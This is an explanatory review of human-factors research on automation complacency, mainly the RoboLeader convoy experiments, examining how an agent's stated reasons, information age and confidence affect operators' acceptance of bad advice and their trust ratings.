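# How the Explanations an Automated Agent Gives Affect Complacency in People Who Monitor It While Doing Other Tasks

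## What complacency means when a person monitors an agent

People who supervise an automated system while doing other work tend to check it too little, so they miss some of its mistakes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this automation complacency and have long studied it. One proposed remedy is to have the system explain its recommendations, which should make it easier for people to catch the bad ones. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is mixed.

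Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested the idea for the US Army Research Laboratory with a simulated convoy. The operator rides in one vehicle, accompanied by two uncrewed vehicles, one on the ground and one in the air. The operator has to spot threats in camera feeds of the surroundings while receiving text messages from a commander. Some messages are meant for other units, and some ask questions the operator must answer. A software agent called RoboLeader manages the route. When the convoy nears a possible hazard, such as fog or heavy traffic, RoboLeader proposes a detour, which the operator must accept or refuse. The proposals are right 66% of the time. When one is wrong, the commander's messages contain the clue.

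Suppose the map shows fog on the road ahead, but the commander has written that the fog has lifted. RoboLeader proposes a detour around the fog, and the operator accepts. The operator could have accepted for several quite different reasons.

### Complacency, automation bias, trust and reliance

Complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation calls for, usually because one assumes that it is working well. Whether an operator is complacent doesn't depend on the outcome. An operator who has stopped reading the commander's messages is complacent even at a junction where RoboLeader is right, and with this agent someone who clicks "accept" every time will be right about two times in three. An operator who reads that the fog has lifted, thinks the message refers to another stretch of road, and accepts the detour has made a mistake but is not complacent.

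How often an operator checks the agent is not enough to show whether they are complacent, because that depends on how much checking the situation calls for. This varies with how reliable the agent is and what else the operator has to do. An agent that errs once in three proposals should be checked nearly every time, but if it errs once in ten thousand, checking every proposal could waste attention better spent on the cameras. Wright and colleagues describe complacent behaviour as occurring when conditions favour doing nothing or repeating the same action. Inexperience, a heavy workload and a consistently reliable system all make it more likely.

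Automation bias is following an automated system's advice when other available information shows that the advice is wrong (an error of commission), or missing a problem because the system did not report it (an error of omission). Accepting the detour despite the commander's message on the screen is an error of commission. It would be an error of omission if RoboLeader proposed nothing when a road was blocked and the operator drove on although the camera showed the obstacle. Every route decision that Wright and colleagues scored begins with a proposal, so their main measure can detect only errors of commission.

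There is some dispute over how distinct complacency and automation bias are. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, treats them as overlapping phenomena that both centre on attention. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which covers the convoy work among other projects, repeats an older description of automation bias as a form of overtrust. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. If people accept bad advice because they think too highly of the agent, correcting their opinion should help, but it may change very little if they accept the advice because they are watching the cameras.

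Trust is a person's attitude towards the agent, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the agent's advice or actions. Over-reliance is accepting them when they are wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting them when they are right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance "misuse" and note that it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

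Operators' attitudes towards an agent often don't match their behaviour. An operator may think poorly of RoboLeader but accept its detours anyway, because looking into them takes time away from the cameras. Another may think well of it but, having read the message, still refuse a detour around fog that has cleared. Wright and colleagues suggest that some operators may go along with the agent because they recognise that they don't know enough to overrule it. This is reliance, and perhaps over-reliance, but it's hard to see it as complacency. In earlier work with RoboLeader, the researchers could not distinguish this from inattentive acceptance.

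In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sort the possible outcomes by whether the advice was right and whether the operator took it. The table lists their labels beside the terms for the convoy decisions.

| Advice | Operator's answer | Outcome | Chen and colleagues' label for the use | Chen and colleagues' label for the trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Correct acceptance | Proper use | Calibrated trust |
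| Right | Refuses | Wrong rejection | Disuse | Distrust |
| Wrong | Refuses | Correct rejection | Proper disuse | Calibrated trust |
| Wrong | Accepts | Wrong acceptance | Misuse | Overtrust |

(They also list the case of a person who overrides bad advice with a bad plan of their own. That can't happen in the convoy, where the only alternative to the detour is the original road.)

The labels in the last column describe an operator's attitude, but a single acceptance is very weak evidence of that attitude. The careful operator who misread the commander's message gets the label "overtrust", while the one who accepts everything unread gets "calibrated trust" two times out of three. The pattern over many decisions is more informative.

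Chen and colleagues also use "reliance" in a narrower sense of their own, for how many sources a person consults before deciding. Someone who consults only the agent has high reliance in this sense, even if they reject most of its proposals. Chen and colleagues use "compliance" for whether the person accepts a proposal. The distinction is useful, and high reliance in this sense is close to what complacency means here. But the following sections use "reliance" in the broader sense, as most of the literature does.

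*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) lists trust, workload, situation awareness and complacency among the "hidden states" of a human operator, and notes that many such states are easy to understand qualitatively but hard to define precisely or measure directly. So experimenters have to pick something they can count. Wright and colleagues count wrong acceptances and treat them as complacent behaviour. They also record how long each decision took, hoping to tell complacency from simple error.

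### Who decides, and who only approves

How much room there is for complacency depends partly on how the person and the machine divide the work. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a ten-level scale for this in 2000. In Wright and colleagues' paraphrase it runs roughly as follows:

1. The system offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The system offers a complete set of options.
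3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a fixed time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It informs the person only on request.
9. It informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Wright and colleagues place the convoy agent at level 5. If the operator ignores a proposed detour, the convoy stays on its original road. At level 6, the convoy would take the detour if the operator didn't respond.

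The approval step lets the person block any change, but it doesn't guarantee their attention, because they can approve a change with one click and without thinking about it. Wright and colleagues argue that as people move up the scale from doing a job to supervising it, they drift "out of the loop" and lose touch with the details they would need to step in.

### What the operator knows, and what the agent shows

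An operator who is out of the loop loses situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Mica Endsley's standard account divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In the convoy example, perception is noticing the fog marker on the map and reading the commander's message. Understanding is realizing from both that the detour avoids a hazard that no longer exists. Projection is expecting the original road to be clear when the convoy gets there. Each level depends on the one before, so an operator who never read the message can't reach the other two.

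People can perceive things without understanding them. Wright and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which an intermediate level of automation improved people's perception of the situation but not their comprehension of it. If that result carries over to the convoy, some operators will see both the marker and the message but never connect them. An explanation from the agent might help them make the connection.

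Chen and colleagues worked out what an agent's display must contain to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. They called the result the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model.

- Level 1 covers what the agent is trying to do: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers why: the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints that the agent took into account.
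- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain the forecast is.

Unlike Endsley's levels, these don't have to build on each other. Someone in a hurry might do well with just the proposed action and the expected outcome, without the reasoning.

In this account, transparency is how far a display lets a person understand the agent's aims, reasons and expectations. Wright and colleagues point out that the field has not settled on this usage, and that some researchers use the word for the operator's own understanding. The distinction matters because an operator may not be looking at the display, however transparent it is.

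*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a later version of the model in which the agent also receives information about the person's goals and reasoning. The convoy operator can't give RoboLeader this information. They can refuse the detour, but they can't explain that the fog has gone.

### Why reasons might help, and why they might not

Wright and colleagues argue that operators who can't see an agent's reasoning have no motive to take part in the decision, so they stop taking part. Showing them the reasoning may keep them engaged. It also helps them check the agent's advice. If the agent gives only "change route," the operator has nothing to compare with the commander's messages, but if it adds "fog ahead," the operator knows exactly which message to look for.

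Chen and colleagues want people's trust in an agent to match its actual reliability. They say explicitly that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If an agent is unreliable, showing people more of how it works should make them trust it less.

Explanations may overload the operator. Chen and colleagues concede that putting more information on a display adds to the operator's work, because there is more to read and process. Wright and colleagues expected an agent's reasons to reduce complacency up to a point, beyond which more information would overwhelm people and make them complacent again.

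A reason can also persuade the operator. The map already shows a fog marker, so the operator may take a message about fog as confirmation. But if the marker and the message both come from the same outdated report, the operator has counted one piece of evidence twice. Overload and persuasion would both show up as wrong acceptances, but they need different fixes. Shorter messages might fix overload, but they wouldn't keep an operator from accepting a brief, plausible reason that is out of date.

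### The three messages

Wright and colleagues compared three kinds of message. In the no-reason condition, RoboLeader recommends a route change without explaining why. In the reason condition, it adds the reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead". In the reason-plus-age condition, it also adds how long ago it received the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". In other messages, the information is four or six hours old.

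The researchers call these conditions ART1, ART2 and ART3 (for "agent reasoning transparency"), but the numbers don't match the three levels of the transparency model. Every message contains the proposed action, which belongs to level 1, and the added reason belongs to level 2. No message contains a level 3 forecast or a probability. The report's age comes closest, since older reports are usually less certain, but the operator has to work out how much less.

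The age of information is how long ago the agent received the report behind its advice. The phrase "time of report" in the 2018 article makes this easy to confuse with when the explanation reaches the operator. An explanation can appear as soon as RoboLeader proposes a detour and still be based on a six-hour-old report. In the convoy experiments, the age of the report varies, but operators who get a reason always get it with the proposal. The experiments therefore can't show whether the same reason would work better if it came earlier, or only after the operator had decided.

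## Telling the operator how old the information is

Wright and colleagues ran two convoy experiments, each comparing the three kinds of message. In the first, people who saw both RoboLeader's reason for a detour and the age of its information accepted more bad detours than people who saw only the reason. Adding the age ought to have helped them catch bad detours, because an operator who learns that a warning is hours old has grounds to doubt it.

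*Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) gives the fullest account of the experiment. Sixty people each made 18 route decisions over three half-hour missions, and six of the 18 proposals were wrong. Twenty people saw each kind of message. On average, people accepted 3.25 of the six wrong proposals when they saw no reason, 1.14 when they saw the reason, and 2.65 when they also saw the age of the information. Adding the age therefore removed about 70% of the benefit of giving a reason.

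| Measure (average per person) | Reason | Reason plus age | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances, of 6 | 1.14 | 2.65 | .016 |
| Wrong rejections, of 12 | 1.10 | 0.75 | .470 |
| Route score, of 18 | 15.70 | 14.70 | .221 |
| Seconds taken over wrong acceptances | 6.09 | 7.90 | .087 |
| Seconds taken over correct rejections | 7.49 | 8.14 | .583 |
| Overall workload rating | 65.18 | 60.70 | .291 |
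| Threats spotted on camera | 45.05 | 44.75 | .934 |

The rise in wrong acceptances is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in the route score easily could be. Wrong acceptances are the better measure of complacency because the route score counts correct acceptances as well as correct rejections. Someone who accepts more readily loses points on the six bad detours but may win some back on the 12 good ones, so the two results don't conflict.

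Showing the age of the information hurt some people's performance much more than others'. Six of the 20 people who saw the age got all 18 decisions right, accounting for half of the perfect scores in the experiment. The other 14 accepted an average of 3.8 of the six wrong proposals and did about as badly as people who got no reason. In the reason condition, nine people accepted no wrong proposals, and the other 11 accepted about two each.

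### What the number was worth

Wright told participants that the number showed when RoboLeader had received its information, but not how to use the number. This was partly deliberate, since Wright chose the information's age as something a designer might plausibly add to a display but a user might not know how to weigh.

The dissertation's appendices include every message, so readers can check whether the number could have helped. In this experiment, 15 of the 18 messages carry the line "TOR: 1", meaning that the time of report was one hour ago. Two show a 2 and one shows a 3. Wright's description of the method mentions ages of four and six hours, but these appear only in the second experiment's messages. The appendices don't mark which proposals were wrong, but readers can identify most of them from the commander's messages.

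The age is uninformative in Mission 1. RoboLeader twice sends the same message proposing a detour around a "Congested Area/Roadblock", with an age of 1. The commander reports an accident before the first proposal, so that detour is right, but writes before the second that the crowd has dispersed, so that one is wrong. All six messages in the mission show an age of 1, so knowing the age doesn't change the one-in-three chance that a proposal is wrong.

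In mission 3, the age of a report indicates whether the proposal based on it is right. RoboLeader proposes a detour around a communications dead zone based on a three-hour-old report, although the commander has already written that communications are back. The other wrong proposal, about fog, is based on a two-hour-old report, while the four right proposals are all based on one-hour-old reports. An operator could have judged all six proposals correctly by rejecting those with reports more than an hour old, without reading the commander's messages.

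That rule fails elsewhere. In mission 1 it accepts both bad detours. In mission 2 the only age above 1 belongs to a gunfire warning that the commander appears to confirm, so the rule rejects a good detour and accepts two bad ones. Overall it gets 13 of the 18 decisions right, one more than accepting every proposal would. One of mission 2's two wrong proposals is hard to identify from the transcripts, and if it is the gunfire warning, the rule gets 15 right. Older reports did accompany wrong advice in one mission, but a participant had no way to know that in advance, and most of the bad advice showed the same age of 1 as the good advice.

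Operators could have made better use of the number by comparing it with the length of a mission, which was about 30 minutes. RoboLeader's newest information was an hour old, so any message that arrived from the commander during a mission was more recent. If the two conflicted, the operator should have believed the commander, unless the commander was also passing on old information. This was true whether RoboLeader's information was one hour old or three. In principle, then, people who saw the age had the strongest grounds for overruling the agent, but they overruled its bad advice less often than people who saw only the reason.

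### Why people may have accepted more bad advice

Wright's preferred explanation is that the number was ambiguous, so people didn't know what to make of it and fell back on the agent's suggestion. The Army report by Wright and colleagues gives the same explanation. If this is right, people should hesitate before accepting wrong proposals, and they should differ a lot from one another, because each of them has to invent a use for the number. The data fit both predictions reasonably well. Wrong acceptances took almost two seconds longer when the age was shown, though this difference could be chance, and the number of errors varied nearly twice as much from person to person. But ambiguity doesn't explain why people erred toward accepting proposals. Some of them should have taken the number as a warning and refused good detours, yet wrong rejections went down, if anything.

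People who saw the age of the information wrongly accepted the agent's advice more often, wrongly rejected it slightly less often, and gave the agent higher trust ratings. Deference to the agent would explain this pattern. A message with a date on it looks well informed, and people may take an age of 1 to mean "fresh". If they think the agent is better informed than they are themselves, they should accept more of its advice, good and bad. However, the drop in wrong rejections could easily be due to chance. People also filled in the trust survey only after all three missions, so their higher trust could be a result of accepting the agent's advice as much as a cause of it.

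Signal detection theory gives a rough way to separate poorer judgement from greater reluctance to say no. Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong advice from right advice, and the criterion is how ready the person is to reject advice of either kind. Both are calculated from the shares of wrong and right proposals that people rejected, which were about 81% and 9% with the reason alone, and 56% and 6% with the age. Each share is converted to a z-score, its position on a standard normal curve. Sensitivity is the difference between the two z-scores, and the criterion is minus half their sum. Sensitivity falls from about 2.2 to 1.7, and the criterion rises from about 0.2 to 0.7, where a higher number means more reluctance to reject. So people seem to have judged the advice less well and also to have been less willing to refuse it, which means ambiguity and deference may each explain part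 of the result. These figures are only a hint, because they come from group averages that combine perfect scorers with people who accepted nearly everything.

The researchers had expected overload, and *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) links the rise in complacent behaviour to increased effort. But the age added only one digit, which seems unlikely to overwhelm anybody. Overloaded people should also report a heavier workload, and the ratings in the dissertation don't show one. Overall workload was lowest in the group that saw the information's age. Ratings of effort barely differed (71.25 with the reason, 72.25 with the age), and ratings of time pressure and frustration fell. Pupils, which widen under mental load, were slightly narrower, though Wright had complete eye data for only 12 people per group.

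Wright replies that participants rated only the workload of choosing routes with RoboLeader, so people who had given up on that task and turned their attention to others would find it easy. People who saw how old the information was did answer more questions correctly about what they had passed on the road, such as how many dump trucks (p = .019), and they were less satisfied with their own performance. But they didn't spot more threats on the cameras, and they took no less time over their route decisions. If they had been neglecting the routes for other tasks, they would probably have made those decisions faster and improved more on the other tasks.

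Decision times don't show whether people who saw the information's age made wrong acceptances out of complacency or after an honest attempt to decide correctly. Their wrong acceptances were slow enough to suggest honest attempts, since an unthinking click would probably be quick. But wrong acceptances took 8.04 seconds in the no-reason condition, slightly longer than with the age, and Wright attributes those errors to complacency, so decision times can't justify explaining the two groups' errors differently.

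Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, tried to separate the two groups by tracking which parts of the screen people looked at. They concluded that people who got no reason were probably complacent, while people who got the reason and the age were more likely "overwhelmed by the amount and/or type of information". This is some evidence against simple neglect. It does less to distinguish the other explanations, because the conclusion covers both overload (too much information) and ambiguity (the wrong type). Gaze is also an indirect guide to thought, since somebody who looks at a message for a long time may be reading it carefully or may be confused.

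Overload seems the weakest explanation. The best seems to be a mixture of ambiguity and deference, in which people weren't sure what the number meant and sided with the agent when unsure. One could test this with the existing data by splitting Wright's error scores, which combine the three missions, by mission. If people took a 1 to mean "fresh", they should have caught far more of the bad detours in mission 3, which showed a 2 and a 3, than in mission 1, where every message showed a 1. If the number merely confused or overwhelmed them, the results should be much the same across missions. A new experiment could also teach one group that a newer message from the commander overrides an older report. If that group's errors disappeared, the problem would be the missing instructions and not the age itself.

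### When the agent states its confidence

The age of a report is an indirect clue to the quality of advice, but a system can also state how likely it is to be right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this with 131 students, who chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A software recommender suggested one of them and was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display also showed how the recommender had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had considered, so a careful student could notice if it had missed something. Separately, 67 of the students saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each suggestion. The researchers explained beforehand that these words meant 90% and 60%.

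Unlike the convoy operators, these students knew what the extra information implied about the chance of an error. They also found out after every mission whether the recommender had been right, and they had no other task. Even so, stating the confidence had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

The students did use it. When the recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its bad advice, but they also rejected more of its good advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. Their criterion shifted a great deal, meaning they became more suspicious of the advice overall, but their sensitivity, the ability to tell good advice from bad, showed no reliable change. Since the two confidence levels came up about equally often, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

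Rejecting the less confident advice without checking it lowers accuracy here. A student who accepts everything is right 75% of the time. One who accepts the highly confident advice and rejects the rest is right 90% of the time on the first half and 40% on the second, which averages 65%. "Somewhat confident" advice is still more likely right than wrong, so the label is useful only if it prompts people to check the advice and they check it successfully.

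The result can be different when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots got automated advice about ice on the aircraft. That system was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw the confidence followed bad advice less often, and a common strategy was to do the opposite whenever confidence was low. With those numbers, doing the opposite is right three times in four and requires no checking.

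Showing the recommender's reasoning had clearer effects than stating its confidence. It made the students faster and better at telling good advice from bad, but nearly all the improvement came from accepting more good advice. They caught no more of the bad advice than before and became more inclined to agree with the recommender in general, so the improvement offers little reassurance about complacency.

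Tatasciore and colleagues point out that earlier studies that found a benefit from graded alarms gave people a second task to do at the same time. A quick signal about where to look may help people more when they are busy. The convoy operators were busy, so the agent's stated confidence might have helped them more than the information's age alone, but neither experiment tested this.

### The age of a weather-radar image

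For years, cockpit displays in many small aircraft have shown weather-radar images received by data link, along with the age of each image. Pilots use the images to stay clear of storms.

A pilot can use the age of a radar image to estimate how far a storm has moved. If the storm is moving at 30 knots and the image is 10 minutes old, the storm has moved about five nautical miles since the image was made. The convoy operators had no comparable rule for estimating how likely it was that the fog had lifted after an hour.

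But the displayed age can understate how old the information is. The US National Transportation Safety Board warned pilots that the indicator counts from when a computer assembled the image out of several older radar scans (General Aviation News, 2012). The board cited two fatal accidents in which the display showed an age of one minute while the weather in the image was up to five to eight minutes old. *Effect of Age of Radar Information on Pilot's Weather Related Judgment* (Hua, 2014) describes one of them, near Brownsville, Tennessee, in 2010. The pilot's display showed severe weather about seven miles from the home base when the storm was already reaching the base.

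Warnings haven't entirely fixed this. In *Accident Analysis*, a column for members of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a flight examiner complains that too many candidates for an instrument rating still mistake the image for the current weather. This is only one examiner's impression, but it suggests that even people who have studied for a test on flying in bad weather make this mistake.

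RoboLeader's number has the same flaw. It measures the time since the agent received a report, not since somebody saw the fog. A report that reached the agent an hour ago could describe the road as it was three hours ago, so an operator who reads the 1 as "one hour out of date" may underestimate how old the information is.

Hua also tested how well people use an age they do understand, by having 21 participants pick the more recent radar image in each of several pairs. They were fastest and most accurate when the display gave the age directly, rather than a clock time or a time in UTC, the standard time used in aviation. Giving the age directly is fairly easy, and RoboLeader's messages did so, although they left out the unit.

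In a second experiment, 30 student pilots saw delayed images of storms, along with the length of the delay and the storm's speed, and estimated how far away the storm was. Even knowing the delay, they tended to underestimate the storm's current distance, which is a safe mistake. But when they had to predict its distance at a later time, with a long delay and a fast storm, they overestimated it. That mistake could kill a pilot, and it occurred when the age of the image matters most. So even people with some training, an explicit delay and a simple formula can adjust too little. The convoy operators had less information and help, and they had to account for the delay while also attending to camera feeds and messages.

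### Explaining before or after the action

In the convoy experiments, the explanation always arrived with the proposal, however old the information behind it was. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, varied the timing of explanations in a driving simulator. Each of 32 people rode in an automated car under four conditions: the car gave no explanation, explained before it acted, explained after it acted, or explained first and then let the driver approve or refuse the action. The last condition resembles the convoy operator's situation. The researchers expected early explanations to work better because they reduce uncertainty and make the driver less likely to be startled. People reported trusting the car more, and preferring it more strongly, when it explained before acting. Anxiety and workload did not differ.

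Earlier driving studies had pointed the same way, but Du and colleagues note that they varied the type of explanation and its timing in different experiments, which made it hard to tell which one mattered. Their study improves on this by comparing the timings directly. But all four of its measures concern how people felt about the car and the ride, and none counts mistakes that people caught or missed. An early explanation gives drivers time to check the car's plan, but it also makes them trust the car more, so they may well not check.

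## What trust ratings show about over-reliance

The convoy experiments suggest that asking people how much they trust an agent could mislead a designer who wants to know whether they rely on it too much. In the first experiment, the group that accepted the fewest bad detours also gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings.

Participants rated the agent once, after all three missions, in a 20-item survey with answers from 1 to 7. Twelve items measured trust ("I can trust the RoboLeader system"), for a total score from 12 to 84 with a midpoint of 48. The other eight measured usability, such as whether the display was confusing, for a total from 8 to 56. Wright and colleagues also counted wrong rejections as a behavioural sign of distrust, but they acknowledge that an operator who has lost track of the situation may also reject good detours.

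The second experiment had 60 new participants and the same three conditions, but the map now showed hazards on the detour as well as on the original road. When the agent gave reasons, it listed these hazards and rated how heavily each one counted.

| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason plus age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Trust (12–84) | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |
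| Usability (8–56) | 46.75 | 40.75 | 45.75 |
| Wrong acceptances, of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Wrong rejections, of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Trust (12–84) | 50.95 | 51.75 | 52.00 |
| Usability (8–56) | 40.35 | 39.45 | 41.60 |
| Wrong acceptances, of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Wrong rejections, of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

In the first experiment, the only reliable difference in trust is between the reason and reason-plus-age groups (p = .029), and even that would not be significant after a strict correction for three comparisons. The gap between the reason and no-reason groups could easily be chance. The differences are also modest. Even the least trusting group averaged about 4.5 per item, slightly above neutral, so its members hardly distrusted the agent.

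Wright and colleagues had predicted the opposite, with trust highest in the reason condition. They now think seeing the reason made people more critical of the agent, which lowered their trust ratings and improved their decisions.

The usability ratings differ more clearly. People rated the agent as less usable when it gave its reason than when it gave none (p = .004), although they made far fewer wrong acceptances when they saw the reason. A company that chose among the three messages by asking users which agent they liked would have rejected the one that worked best.

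In the second experiment, the groups barely differed in trust or in wrong acceptances. This doesn't repeat the pattern from the first experiment, though it doesn't contradict it.

### When lower trust means refusing everything

Comparing the two experiments doesn't clearly show that less trusting people monitor better. Among people who got no reason, trust was about eight points lower in the second experiment (p = .035). They accepted only one bad detour on average, down from more than three, but they also refused almost four good detours, up from fewer than one.

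In the no-reason condition, people in the second experiment were hardly better at telling bad advice from good than people in the first, but they were much more willing to refuse advice of either kind. Sensitivity, calculated from the group averages using signal detection theory, was about 1.4 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second, while the criterion for refusing advice fell from about 0.8 to −0.2. Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra hazards on the map gave people more reasons to refuse.

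Low trust scores and few wrong acceptances are not enough to show better monitoring, because they can occur without any improvement in judgement. An operator who refuses every detour will never wrongly accept one, but will drive the convoy into every real hazard. In the reason condition, the average route score was lower in the second experiment (13.30 out of 18) than in the first (15.70).

### Calibrated to what?

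Neither high nor low trust is good in itself, so researchers usually ask whether trust is well calibrated, meaning that it follows the agent's actual reliability. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts a reliable agent because of its friendly voice has an appropriate level of trust, but for the wrong reason, and would probably keep trusting the agent if it became less reliable.

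RoboLeader was equally reliable in every condition of both experiments, so its reliability can't explain why one group trusted it more than another. If the differences in the first experiment are real, at least one group's trust was poorly calibrated. We can't tell which from the scores, because nobody knows what score out of 84 is appropriate for an agent that is right two times in three. A score of 54 might be about right or still too high.

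Wright and colleagues conclude that giving people the agent's reason helped them calibrate their trust. Their best evidence is that people refused more bad detours without refusing significantly more good ones. This shows that people relied on the agent more appropriately, which is arguably more important than how they rated their trust, but it doesn't show that those ratings were well calibrated.

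Trust ratings and over-reliance can differ because a rating sums up the agent as a whole, while an operator has to judge one proposal at a time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, draws the same distinction. A good operator disbelieves RoboLeader about the fog and believes it about the roadblock ten minutes later, but a single rating at the end of the day can't record both judgments. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much research still uses one overall rating.

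To test calibration properly, an experimenter would have to vary the agent's reliability. Some groups could work with an agent that is right 90% of the time and others with one that is right half the time. If reasons help people calibrate their trust, trust ratings for the two agents should differ more when the agents give reasons.

### Why three averages can't show that distrust improves checking

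In the first experiment, Wright and colleagues randomly assigned people to different messages, so they can conclude that the message affected wrong acceptances. They didn't vary trust itself, so they can't tell whether the message worked by lowering it. The agent's reason may have shown people what to check, however much they trusted the agent. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that designers should make people trust agents a little less.

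The ratings came after the missions, so good monitoring could have lowered trust rather than the other way around. Someone who caught five of the six bad proposals had seen the agent fail five times, while someone who accepted all six might not have noticed any failures. If this explanation is right, a designer who lowered trust by some other means would not improve monitoring.

The comparison also rests on only three averages, so the same group would come lowest on both measures one time in three even if trust had nothing to do with wrong acceptances. The other two groups don't fit the pattern. The group that saw the age of the information was the most trusting, but the group that got no reason accepted more bad detours.

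A better analysis would compare people within each condition to see whether those who trusted the agent more also accepted more of its bad advice. It would be better still to change trust directly, for example by telling people different things about the agent's past record, and to ask for ratings between missions as well as at the end.

### Telling people why an aid might err

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, came closer to changing trust directly. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. The students at first assumed the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who got this explanation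 trusted and relied on the aid more, including when this was unwarranted.

The same explanation that kept people from abandoning a good aid over a few mistakes also made them more forgiving of a bad one. A plausible account of an aid's weaknesses may lead people to see each mistake as a known exception when they should count it as evidence about how good the aid is.

This may apply to the convoy operators who saw the age of the information. RoboLeader's reasons explained why it recommended a detour, but only the age gave operators a clue to why it might be wrong. The operators who saw the age trusted RoboLeader most. But nobody had told them that old reports cause mistakes, so the two cases are only loosely similar.

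### Low ratings, high reliance

In their influential review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. A recent set of experiments shows how far reliance can diverge from trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, and then discuss five of them with a language model acting as an adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

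In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every discussion. Those whose adviser had been wrong all four times still switched to its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% for those whose adviser had always been right. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow such advice in a real situation, the students with the bad adviser gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7.

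The researchers had picked the question on which each student was least confident, so the students had little to lose by switching. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, anyone with only the ratings would have badly underestimated how much these students relied on the adviser.

Another 128 students went through the same procedure without learning the correct answers. They switched 88% to 90% of the time, whatever the adviser's record, but they judged that the always-right adviser made mistakes less often than the other two. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may have had a faint sense that something was wrong, too weak to change what they did. Or they may have based their ratings partly on how often they had gone along with the adviser, which is the same reversal of cause and effect that could explain the convoy ratings.

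Feedback still mattered in a harder test, where the adviser tried to talk students out of a correct answer they were 95% sure of. With feedback, 67% of students gave in to an adviser with a perfect record and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These students had no other task, and they were debating questions rather than supervising an agent. But people who monitor an agent often get little feedback too. In the convoy study, operators could tell from the commander's messages when RoboLeader was wrong, and there is no other feedback on route decisions in the published procedure. An operator who stopped reading the messages would no longer have learned of the agent's mistakes, so nothing would have lowered their trust.

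People may also rely on a source because it's convenient. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students said they trusted human experts more than AI but consulted AI more. One knew AI makes mistakes but liked being able to use it "privately without anyone judging me". Making such a student more suspicious of AI might not change their use of it much, because they are already suspicious.

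### Are some people more prone to complacency?

Participants also differed widely from one another, which averages don't show. Wright and colleagues tried to predict these differences from tests and questionnaires completed beforehand. The most obvious candidate was the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, which measures attitudes towards automation. Its 16 scored items give a total between 16 and 80, and a high score is meant to identify people likely to become complacent.

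In the first experiment, the scale didn't predict correct rejections, trust, usability or situation awareness. In the second, people with higher scores did worse on the route task (p = .004). Scoring ten points higher was associated with almost three fewer correct route decisions out of 18. Wright and colleagues had expected such traits to matter more in the second experiment because the extra information would put people under greater strain. But people in the second experiment didn't report a heavier workload than those in the first, so strain doesn't explain the change very well.

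High scorers in the second experiment also gave the agent lower combined ratings for trust and usability (p = .007) and rejected more of its good advice (p = .010). Neither result is what one would expect from people who rely too much on automation.

The scoring might explain this. Wright and colleagues describe answers running from 1 for "Strongly agree" to 5 for "Strongly disagree". If they scored statements in favour of automation that way, people with high totals would be wary of automation, which would explain their low trust ratings. Every participant in the second experiment scored below 48, the scale's neutral point, which also fits this reading. This is only a conjecture, and Wright and colleagues treat high scores as high complacency potential, but the scoring would be worth checking before anyone used the scale to select operators.

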